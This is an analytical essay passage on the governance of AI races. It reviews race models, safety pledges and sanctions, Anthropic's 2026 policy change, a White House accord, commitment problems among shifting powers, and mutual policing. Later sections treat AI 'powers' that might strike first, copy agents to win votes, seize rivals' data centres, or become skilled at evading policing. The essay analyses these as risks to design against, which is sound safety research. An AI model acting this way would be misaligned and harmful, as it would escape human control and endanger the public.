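*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without selection, in which each team makes its best choice given what the others do. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

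A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that slightly reduces its safety level s gains se/µ per unit of reduction, because it becomes more likely to win. It loses 1/n per unit, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so less to lose by reducing safety.

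If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. When the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.3. If it took more care, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it.

The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1. A higher µ means capability matters more to the outcome and cutting corners matters less.

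| µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception in the table is when teams know only their own capability and µ is 10. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60% in the table falls to 20%.

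More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also tends to increase the risk, although agents need to see one another's violations to enforce a rule. Teams in this model learn how close their rivals are, but they have made no promises to check. An inspector who reported whether a company had run its safety tests, but not how good its latest model was, might help rivals enforce a pledge without giving them the information that increases the risk. When both enmity and µ are low, knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk instead. With five teams, e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 72% if each team knows only its own.

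### When unsafe development spreads

A group around the computer scientist The Anh Han (not the Han who tested collusion among agents, as described above) added selection to the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, pair developers from a large population and let each follow safety precautions or ignore them. The model has seven main parameters:

- W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish the race.
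- B is the prize for finishing first, and b is a smaller benefit that the two developers share each round in proportion to their speed.
- c is what a safe developer spends on precautions each round.
- s is the speed of an unsafe developer, which is greater than 1. A safe developer has a speed of 1.
- pᵣ is the probability that a developer that always ignores safety has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. The risk is proportionally lower for one that ignores safety only some of the time.
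- p_fo is the probability, in each round, that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing from that round.

Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit-for-tat, starting with safety. A developer's fitness is its average payoff per round, and developers tend to imitate those with higher fitness. At the imitation strength in most of the paper's examples, a developer earning 51 that compares itself with one earning 61 switches to the other's strategy 73% of the time.

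For example, let W be 100, B 10,000, b 4, c 1 and s 1.5, and suppose nobody detects unsafe developers. Two safe developers share a prize worth 100 per round, so each gets 50, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes two-thirds as long to finish and wins the whole prize, which is then worth 150 per round. It also gets 2.4 from the market. If pᵣ is 60%, it keeps these earnings only 40% of the time, so it averages about 61 per round.

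| Risk of disaster (pᵣ) | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

With a 20% risk, both developers earn more if both are unsafe. With a 60% risk, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 90% risk, safety spreads without regulation.

When the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, two simple formulas separate these cases. Developers as a group earn more from safety if

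pᵣ > 1 − 1/s

and imitation favours safety in the long run if

pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3s)

Two developers who make the same choice each get half the prize, and an unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe one. The 3 appears because, added across both kinds of rival, an unsafe developer gets three times as much as a safe one. When s is 1.5, the formulas give 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because unsafe development spreads there even though all the developers would be better off with safety. They call the range below it the innovation zone and the range above it the compliance zone.

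The upper part of the dilemma zone is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a population of safe developers can repel a few unsafe ones. With a 75% risk, an unsafe developer earns only 38 against a safe one, and safety holds until about 41% of developers are unsafe. Safety therefore has the smaller basin of attraction and loses in the long run, for the same reason that recursive enforcers do in the farm economy.

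The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers in each race, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. With five developers and s at 1.5, the zone extends from 33% to 94%. A law may therefore be needed for five rivals even if it is unnecessary for two.

In a long race, where the prize is so distant that only the benefits along the way count, two safe developers in the example earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each before allowing for disasters. Both are then better off unsafe unless the risk of disaster exceeds 50%. But if nobody detects unsafe developers, conditional safety has the long-run advantage once the risk reaches 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking.

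That advice depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also examine disasters that harm the rival developer, and find that these leave both boundaries unchanged when the race is short, but their model does not include harm to the public. In the example with a 20% risk, unsafe development earns each developer 10.6 more per round than safe development. If it also causes outsiders more than 10.6 in expected harm per developer per round, safety is better overall, and the "innovation zone" is another dilemma.

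### Voluntary pledges with sanctions

A regulator could penalise all unsafe development, but in the innovation zone this would make the developers worse off. To avoid that, the regulator would have to know how risky unsafe development is, and how much faster it is, before the technology exists. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to accept sanctions.

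Before a race, any developer may pledge to be safe in every round, and the pledge takes effect only if its rival pledges too. A developer that refuses can ignore safety without penalty. One that pledges and then breaks the pledge has its speed cut by s_β. Either the rival imposes this penalty, slowing itself by s_α, or an outside institution does. Pledging may also involve a small expense, which the figures below leave out.

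The model has five types of developer:

- Punishing pledgers keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Lenient pledgers keep the pledge but never punish, so they are second-order free riders.
- Cheats pledge and then ignore safety.
- Open refusers do not pledge and ignore safety.
- Independent safe developers do not pledge but are always safe.

When an institution does the punishing, there are no punishing pledgers. The scheme depends on the fact that both kinds of honest pledger ignore safety if their rival refuses to pledge. With the payoffs in the table above and a 60% risk, two honest pledgers earn 51 each. If one developer refuses, both race and earn 30.8 each, so a refuser can never exploit a safe pledger. Honest pledgers therefore do better than refusers and spread.

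With a 20% risk, two honest pledgers still earn 51 each, but any pair that includes a refuser earns 61.6 each. Refusers do better, and nobody punishes them. If an institution instead cut the speed of every unsafe developer by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, two unsafe developers would earn only 21.6 each. Safety would then take over, and both would earn 51 instead of 61.6. The pledge avoids this over-regulation even though no regulator knows which zone the race is in.

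Han and colleagues found that, in the long run, open refusers prevailed when the risk was low, punishing pledgers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers prevailed at higher risks.

Han and colleagues report results only for particular sanctions, but the payoffs imply how large a sanction must be to deter cheats. With a 60% risk and an institution that catches every cheat, cutting a cheat's speed by about 0.25 is enough to make a lone cheat earn less than the honest pledgers around it. Cheats still have the larger basin of attraction, because a cheat that remains even slightly faster than its rival takes the whole prize. Honest pledgers gain the long-run advantage only when the cut reaches 0.5, which cancels the cheat's lead in speed. With a 75% risk, a cut of about 0.17 is enough to give them that advantage.

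If the rival punishes the cheat itself, it must also stay ahead of the cheat after slowing down. That requires s_β − s_α to exceed s − 1, which is 0.5 in the example. In one of the paper's two main cases, punishing slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, which leaves the punisher at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5. In the other, punishing slows both by 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive in the long run. Even so, unsafe development in the dilemma zone was less common with pledges than with the same punishment and no pledges.

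The scheme relies on developers learning the true risk from one another's results. A developer that believes the risk is 20% when it is 60% will refuse to pledge, and its rival will then race as well. Imitation could correct this mistake over many races as disasters accumulate, but not if the first disaster is irreversible. Developers also have a reason to underestimate the risk of their own products. The analysis of pledges covers only two developers at a time. In a larger group, if one refusal cancelled everyone's pledge, a single developer that underestimated the risk could start a race among all of them.

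An institution may also neglect its task. In the example with a 60% risk and a speed cut of 1, punishing more than about 17% of cheats is enough to make a lone cheat do worse than honest pledgers, and punishing more than about 22% gives honesty the long-run advantage. But nothing in the model keeps the institution even this active. The institution has no payoff of its own, and when most developers are honest, it could stop checking for a long time before anyone noticed.

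In a later research agenda, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose modelling firms, users and regulators as groups that adapt to one another. They warn that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large effects that depend on what came before. In the example, if the institution's punishment rate fell from 25% to 20%, the long-run advantage would pass from honest pledgers to cheats, and restoring the old rate might not quickly restore honesty.

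### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

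Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for joint action by the industry. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

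The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave TIME a more competitive reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A conditionally safe developer reasons this way. The original pledge was closer to the strategy of an independent safe developer, which earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival in the example above, whatever the level of risk.

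Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise, but they disagreed about what it had promised. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that developers would delay if necessary. The participant conceded that it did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as promising a delay only if others delayed too. The description also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce universally.

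Anthropic described the policy as voluntary in its announcement and mentioned no penalty for abandoning it. The company could lose the trust of customers, employees and the public, but it could also amend the text on its own. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. A pledge in the model is much firmer because it lasts for the whole race, so a developer that falls behind cannot withdraw. A sanction that applied only to secret cheating would not have affected Anthropic, which announced the change publicly. A binding pledge would therefore also need rules about withdrawal, such as a long notice period.

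The episode is weak evidence of selection against a costly rule. Competition played a part, but two of Anthropic's three stated reasons would be serious problems even for a company that was not falling behind its rivals. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to pause at that threshold is hard to keep or enforce. A single company's decision also cannot show how strategies spread. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so imitation had earlier helped safety policies spread. Stronger evidence of selection would be a series of developers weakening their pledges after losing customers to rivals with weaker ones.

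### The White House accord

Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a joint accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Unlike with Anthropic's pledge to pause, several rivals agreed to the same measures, which reduces the disadvantage of acting alone.

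The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

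None of these reports describes a penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) says the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord therefore has the model's pledging stage but no sanction. Without a sanction, a developer in the example with a 60% risk could pledge, cheat and earn 61 instead of 51.

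The comparison exaggerates the temptation to break the accord, because companies can comply without slowing down. Hiring an auditor is a minor expense for companies of this size, and all six may well do it. But hiring one does not commit a company to delay a release if the auditor finds a problem. Full compliance with the December deadlines would therefore be weak evidence that the companies would keep a promise that made them lose ground to their rivals.

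Outsiders can check some of the deadlines more easily than others. They can check whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December, but "minimum internal standards" leaves each company to decide what is adequate, so a company could comply on paper with very weak standards. The auditors could help by publishing what the standards require and whether the company meets them, without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

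Congress could later add a penalty for breaking the pledge without requiring companies to sign it. In the model, a fine would have the same effect as slowing a company down if it removed what the company gained by cheating. A fixed fine might be too small when the prize is very large, whereas delaying the company's next release would take away its lead. But the six signatories are all American, so a law that slowed only them could let a developer that never signed win the prize.

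## Founding rules among powers whose strength changes

The *founding rules* are all the constraints that a group of powers agrees on at the start, including the rules for changing them. A *power* is a company, state or bloc of AI systems strong enough to resist the others in the group on its own. A sanction deters a power from breaking the rules only while those who impose it are strong enough to harm that power. If the powers are about equally strong when they agree and then grow at different rates, the rules can fail even if no power changes its aims.

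Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war destroys resources and some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off. One reason is that each side may misjudge the other's strength or resolve. Powell concentrates on cases where both sides know everything relevant, but neither can bind itself to keep the agreement later. In 1939, for example, Britain was becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, which made war more likely because Britain was unwilling to concede it.

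### An equal split between two powers

Suppose two powers have 100 units to divide each period and have agreed to split them equally. Either can start a fight instead, which destroys 20 units and gives the winner the other 80. If each has a 50% chance of winning, a fight brings 40 units on average, so both prefer the agreed 50. If one power grows until it has a 70% chance, a fight brings it 56 on average, so it breaks the agreement. The equal split fails once either side's chance exceeds 62.5%. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, likewise finds that a self-enforcing constitution is easier to design if no party has a big advantage in conflict.

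The fight may start before the balance shifts. Suppose the powers are equal in the first of two periods, but both know that one will have a 70% chance of winning a fight in the second. A fight in the first period destroys 20 units once, and the winner keeps everything else from both periods. If the declining power complies, it gets 50 units in the first period. The rising power then breaks the rule in the second, when the declining power's 30% chance of winning is worth 24 units. The declining power's total is 74. If it instead strikes in the first period, it has an even chance of winning 180 units, which is worth 90. It therefore strikes while the rising power is still keeping the rule.

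A rising power would gladly promise not to exploit its later strength. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this promise would be worthless once the rising power was dominant.

Changing the split can solve the problem. In the second period, the rising power will accept anything above 56 units and the declining power anything above 24, so they can agree to give the declining power any amount between 24 and 44. The table compares two plans that change the split with the fixed rule and with war.

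| Course of events | Declining power's total | Rising power's total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, which the rising power then breaks | 50 + 24 = 74 | 50 + 56 = 106 |
| Declining power strikes first | 90 | 90 |
| Split of 66–34, then 30–70 | 96 | 104 |
| Split of 50–50, then 42–58 | 92 | 108 |

A first-period share of 66 units leaves the declining power no worse off than a war would, even if it expects only 24 later. Both sides gain only if they also settle the second period peacefully. If the rising power took its 34 units and then fought, it would average 90, the same as in an immediate war.

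The last plan starts with the equal split and schedules a change in advance. In the second period, the rising power gets 58 under the plan and would get 56 by fighting, while the declining power gets 42 and would get 24, so neither gains by fighting. The rising power might still demand more, because its rival would accept as little as 24 to avoid a fight, so the schedule works only if both powers treat it as settled. A rule that adjusts to the powers' strength can therefore survive, whereas a fixed equal split fails in any case.

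### When no new split is enough

Renegotiation has limits. In the first period, the declining power can receive at most all 100 units. After the shift, the rising power will accept no less than it could expect from fighting. The table shows results for longer versions of the example, where the shift still comes after the first period and a fight still destroys 20 units once.

| Number of periods | Declining power's total if it strikes first | Most it could get peacefully |
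|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 144 |
| 3 | 140 | 174 |
| 4 | 190 | 204 |
| 5 | 240 | 234 |
| 10 | 490 | 384 |

With five or more periods, the rising power cannot make a believable offer that is good enough. A longer future increases what the winner gains, while the damage stays the same.

In Powell's version, the future is unlimited and a war permanently destroys a fraction d of all output. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ after the first round. If states care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the declining state prefers war when

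Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys 20% of output, the rival fights only when the rising state's chance of winning will grow by more than 25 percentage points. If that chance goes from 50% to 70%, the rising state can demand 56% of future output, which leaves its rival 44%. The rival would average only 40% by fighting at once, so peace is possible. If the chance instead rises to 80%, the rival can keep only 36%, so it fights.

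The speed of the shift also matters. In the ten-period example with one-off damage, suppose the rising power's chance of winning a war jumps from 50% to 68% in the second period. The declining power can get at most 402 units by waiting and 490 by striking, so it does better to strike. But if the chance rises by 2 points per period, reaching 68% in the tenth, the powers can avoid war in every period. They can start with a split of about 68 to 32 in the declining power's favour and adjust it each period, until the rising power takes about 64 units in the ninth.

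### Other forms of the commitment problem

Powell finds the same problem when striking first is an advantage. If whichever power attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52 units from attacking, and no division of 100 units can give both of them 52. A power that keeps negotiating gives its rival the advantage, so negotiating itself shifts the balance of power.

States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as a mountain pass, so each concession strengthens the other side's next demand. Powell builds on a model by James Fearon in which states avoid war through a series of concessions, as long as small concessions shift the balance of power only slightly. A concession that causes a large jump in power can lead to war. If fighting destroys 20% of output, a jump of 25 points is enough to guarantee war between sufficiently patient states.

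Powell argues that disputes over prizes that seem impossible to divide are also commitment problems. Two equal powers could toss a coin for such a prize worth 100, which would give each an average of 50, compared with 40 from fighting. But the loser of the toss would get nothing by accepting the result, and so would rather fight for an average of 40.

Keeping the peace can also become too expensive. Suppose each power must spend 2 of its 50 units every period to deter the other. Each then keeps 480 units over ten periods, while an immediate fight is worth 490 if the winner no longer needs to arm, so even this small expense makes war more attractive. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

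Finally, a power's leaders may gain from a fight that harms the power as a whole. Suppose the faction in office keeps 80% of what its side gets and the faction out of office gets 20%. Under the equal split, leaders with a 50% chance of staying in office expect 25 units. If winning a war would raise that chance to 90%, they expect about 30 units from fighting, even though their side's average falls from 50 to 40. A safety agreement between companies could fail this way if an executive's job depended on beating the rival.

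### Rules for changing the rules

If a rule has to adjust, the powers need a procedure for changing it, and they may want to change that procedure too. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) examines which voting rules would survive a vote on themselves. In its model, each voter has some probability of favouring a future change and cares only about whether the group's decision matches their own preference. A voting rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs to pass. The rule is *self-stable* if no alternative rule has the support of s or more voters.

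In one example, six of ten voters are each 99% likely to favour any given change, and the other four are each only 1% likely to. The six would prefer a threshold of four votes. If exactly four voters favour a change, they almost certainly all belong to the group of six, so each of the six has about a two-thirds chance of favouring it. By similar reasoning, the other four would prefer a threshold of eight.

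Under simple majority rule, with a threshold of six, the six have just enough votes to lower the threshold to four, and they would do so. The cautious four would then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the other six could not reverse that. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. In another example, with five voters, no rule is self-stable. Two voters would raise a threshold of two to three, and three voters would lower it again.

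Many groups therefore make it harder to change their voting rules than to make ordinary decisions. Barbera and Jackson describe an exception in California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds vote but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a vote of 53.4% lowered it to 55%. When a company can amend its safety pledge alone, the threshold for changing the pledge is just one party's agreement.

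Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if amendments to it require unanimity, because at least one voter always opposes raising the threshold and at least one opposes lowering it. A two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always enough. In one example, 11 of 16 voters want a threshold below a majority, which is enough votes to adopt it.

Unanimity is harmless in the example with two powers, because both prefer a new split to war. With many parties, one can block a change that all the others need. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to approve amendments, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal blocked a national import duty. According to Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, the Articles also made national measures almost impossible to enforce and made it harder for the government to adapt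 to unforeseen events. The framers of the 1787 constitution bypassed the amendment rule by declaring that ratification by nine of the thirteen states would put the new constitution into effect. A rule that is self-stable on paper can therefore still be replaced by parties that act outside it.

### Why a disliked constitution can last

Barbera and Jackson's voters compare two rules as if the one they chose would last. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) instead assumes that players are patient and look ahead. Each constitution in the model determines what the players receive and which groups can replace it. A constitution is stable if no group with the power to replace it prefers another stable constitution. Players may prefer an unstable constitution, but they do not choose it, because they know it will not last.

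Their example is a country where an elite rules as an absolute monarchy. The payoffs in the table are invented but ranked in the same order as in the example.

| Constitution | Elite's payoff | Middle class's payoff | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 5 | 2 | Elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 6 | 5 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 3 | 8 | Middle class |

Both groups prefer constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy. But once the middle class had the power to change the constitution, it would introduce democracy, and the elite's payoff would fall to 3. The elite therefore sticks with absolute monarchy. If it could keep a reliable veto over the move to democracy, it would accept constitutional monarchy, and both groups would be better off.

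Looking ahead also changes the outcome among the ten voters above. The six who favour change would lower the threshold from six to five and stop there. They would all prefer a threshold of four, but that would let the cautious voters raise it to eight, which they do not have the votes to do at five. A rule can thus last even though a majority prefers another and has the votes to adopt it.

This kind of stability depends on the players being patient and correctly predicting what would follow a change. If the elite cared mainly about the near future, it might accept constitutional monarchy for the temporary gain. A power that wrongly fears a chain of further demands may refuse a harmless amendment, and the founding rules may then stay fixed until someone breaks them by force.

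### A constitution as a signal to resist

When there are three or more powers, the weaker ones can defend the rules together if they agree on when to act. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In an example with invented numbers, a ruler can take 3 units from one of two groups each period. The ruler falls if both groups resist but not if only one does, and each group that resists loses 1 unit. The victim wants to resist if the other group will join in, but the other group has lost nothing and would rather keep its unit. The ruler can therefore exploit one group at a time.

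The groups do better if each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. If joint resistance collapsed and the ruler chose victims at random, each group would lose 1.5 units per period on average. Giving up 1 unit now is therefore worthwhile if it preserves joint resistance for even one more period. The groups also have to agree on what counts as an attack, and a constitution helps by stating limits that both can recognise. A ruler who expects joint resistance has a selfish reason to respect those limits. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general and argue that rules can coordinate punishment by ordinary people only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness.

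The arrangement is fragile if the ruler always picks the same victim, because the other group then gains nothing by helping. It also fails if the ruler becomes strong enough to defeat both groups. Suppose one of three powers has 40% of their combined strength and the other two have 30% each, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight. The strongest power has a 57% chance of beating either rival alone but only a 40% chance of beating both together. Once it has more than half of the combined strength, it will probably win even if the others respond together, so a shared signal no longer protects them.

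Weingast's *American Civil War Project* applies this reasoning to the "balance rule" in the United States, which gave the slave states a veto over national attacks on slavery. Each expansion into new territory reopened the question of how to maintain the balance. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 extended the rule, but attempts at another compromise failed in 1861. The rule kept the peace for decades by protecting slavery, so the stability of founding rules is not evidence that they are just. Mittal and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery.

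Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of just 16 years. They argue that a democracy survives only if every party with the power to disrupt it has a reason not to.

### Which assumptions hold for AI powers

These models describe states, voters and social groups, so applying them to AI powers requires inference. Rapid growth probably makes the commitment problem worse. If a power's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, the equal split above fails once one power is two-thirds stronger than the other. A power that grows 5% per year faster than its rival takes more than ten years to reach that lead. A power that doubles its strength every year while its rival's stays constant reaches it in about nine months, before an annual review could adjust the split. Founding rules for AI powers might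 therefore need reviews triggered whenever the balance shifts by a set amount, or formulas that adjust each power's share automatically.

Both require the powers to measure one another's strength. Detailed knowledge of rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so an inspector could report only whether the balance of power had crossed an agreed threshold.

Barbera and Jackson give every voter one vote, which would be a mistake for agents that can copy themselves. If four of ten agents each made two copies of themselves, they and their copies would hold 12 of 18 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. Votes should therefore belong to powers rather than individual agents, and the founding rules should cover what happens if a power splits in two.

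Copying could also make striking first less attractive. The declining power in the two-period example strikes because victory would settle both periods. If the rising power could restore its agents from backups and regain its strength, victory would settle only the first, and striking would bring 40 + 24 = 64 units instead of 74. But backups are of little use without computers to run them on, so a winner that seized its rival's data centres might keep its advantage for a long time, especially if new chips were scarce. Like the mountain pass, computing capacity makes whoever gains it stronger in the next negotiation, so transferring it in small amounts should be safer than handing over one decisive facility.

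Better verification helps most when a shift in power comes from a deliberate decision that rivals could otherwise miss. According to Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investment. Rivals who can see the investment can deter it by threatening to attack before it takes effect, but if they cannot see it, they may attack on mere suspicion. Inspections of data centres might therefore prevent both secret build-ups and wars over build-ups that never happened, if inspectors could recognise the relevant computers and programs.

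Checking what a power does now does not show what it will do when it is stronger. The declining power in the example knows everything and still strikes. To prevent this, the rising power would have to bind its future self. AI agents may be able to do this better than governments can. The rising power could give control of the second-period division to an agent whose constitution guarantees the rival 42 units, and let the rival inspect that agent. But whoever owns the agent's computers could replace the agent after the shift in power. The promise would be believable only if the rival controlled something the rising power could not quickly replace, such as part of the hardware the agent runs on.

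## Limiting the competition itself

Fines, trade refusals and joint resistance all leave an agent with something to gain by breaking a rule, so they work only if the agent loses more than it gains. Another approach is to remove the gain. If a selfish farm could not win extra land however much it invested, selfishness would give it no advantage, and nobody would have to punish it. Living things rely heavily on this.

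### Mutual policing

In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) asked how the small replicating molecules of early life could have formed cells, when parasites that used a group's resources without contributing should have outcompeted the other molecules. He proposed that members of a group can evolve to restrain one another.

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a simple version of the model. Each member puts some effort, a, into policing the others and some effort, z, into grabbing a larger share of the group's resources. The group averages are ā and z̄. A member's fitness is

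w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first factor is the strength the member has left after policing and competing. Policing reduces it by c per unit of effort, and competing reduces it by d. The second is the member's share of the resources. Policing ensures that a fraction ā of the resources is divided equally, and members get the rest in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced competition rises.

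The result depends on relatedness, r, which measures how closely a member resembles its group as a whole, itself included. It is 1 for identical copies and 1/n for n unrelated members. If d is 0 and nobody polices, competition settles at z = 1 − r, which leaves each member with a fitness of r. Ten unrelated members therefore waste nine-tenths of what they could have had. Policing can spread from zero if

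r < 1 − c

Policing therefore spreads more easily among strangers than among close relatives, who already hold back from competing and so gain little from it. Members of a group who compete heavily with one another have little to lose by trying it. The table shows what the equations imply when c is 0.2.

| Relatedness | Fitness without policing | Does policing spread? | Long-run fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
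| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |

This is encouraging for agents from rival companies, which have little in common. But policing spreads in the model because it makes the group more productive. Sending beer to humans doesn't make the group more productive, so the model gives no reason to expect farms to police that rule.

The change can also take a very long time. *The evolution of competition and policing* tracks the genes explicitly and finds that a population can linger at other mixtures of the two traits. The population takes on the order of 1/μ² generations to approach Frank's equilibrium, where μ is the mutation rate. With one mutation per thousand copies, that is about a million generations.

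Policing can also make members compete harder, because some of their effort goes into evading it. In Frank's model, raising the level of policing, ā, from 0 to 0.5 in a group of ten unrelated members raises their competitiveness, z, from 0.9 to about 1.6. If the policing then stopped suddenly, the group's output would fall to zero, which is lower than if it had never been policed. A regulator that held back AI competition for years and then lost its powers might similarly leave agents that had become very good at evasion.

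Finally, stronger members tend to take over the policing. Frank (1996) added differences in resources to the model, so that policing uses a smaller fraction of a stronger member's resources. Even small differences lead stronger members to police much more and weaker ones to stop. Mutual policing can therefore turn into control by a few without anyone planning it.

### Fair chromosomes and rebellious cells

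Chromosomes come in pairs, and each egg or sperm gets one from each pair. Normally both have an equal chance, so a chromosome can spread only by helping the organism have more offspring. Some chromosomes skew those odds in their own favour. One that got into 95% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50% could spread while rare even if it cut the number of those offspring by 47%. Other genes are passed on less often as a result, so selection favours any that can suppress the skew.

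Suppression can evolve quickly. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reports that American fruit flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome and can make flies sterile.

The equivalent for Chassang's farms would be a lottery for vacant plots. A selfish farm could still invest twice as much as its neighbours, but it would be no more likely to win land. Selection against sharing would stop, although random rewriting of the farms' principles would still weaken the rule. Good harvests would no longer help a farm win land either, so farms that planted rotten seeds would spread as easily as the rest. Organisms avoid this problem because the equal chances apply only within each organism, while organisms still compete with one another.

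Bodies have to restrain their cells as well. An animal's cells normally all descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry almost the same genes. Many animals also set aside, early in development, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, so the others cannot have descendants outside the body. Biologists disagree about which matters more. Frank reports that Leo Buss emphasised the early separation, while John Maynard Smith thought that starting from a single cell was enough.

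Cancer occurs when these restraints fail. Mutant cells multiply faster than their neighbours, even though they usually die with the body they kill. Selection favours them because cells reproduce much faster than whole animals. Similarly, a company might replace its agents every day but take years to go bankrupt, so a harmful kind of agent could spread inside it long before it failed.

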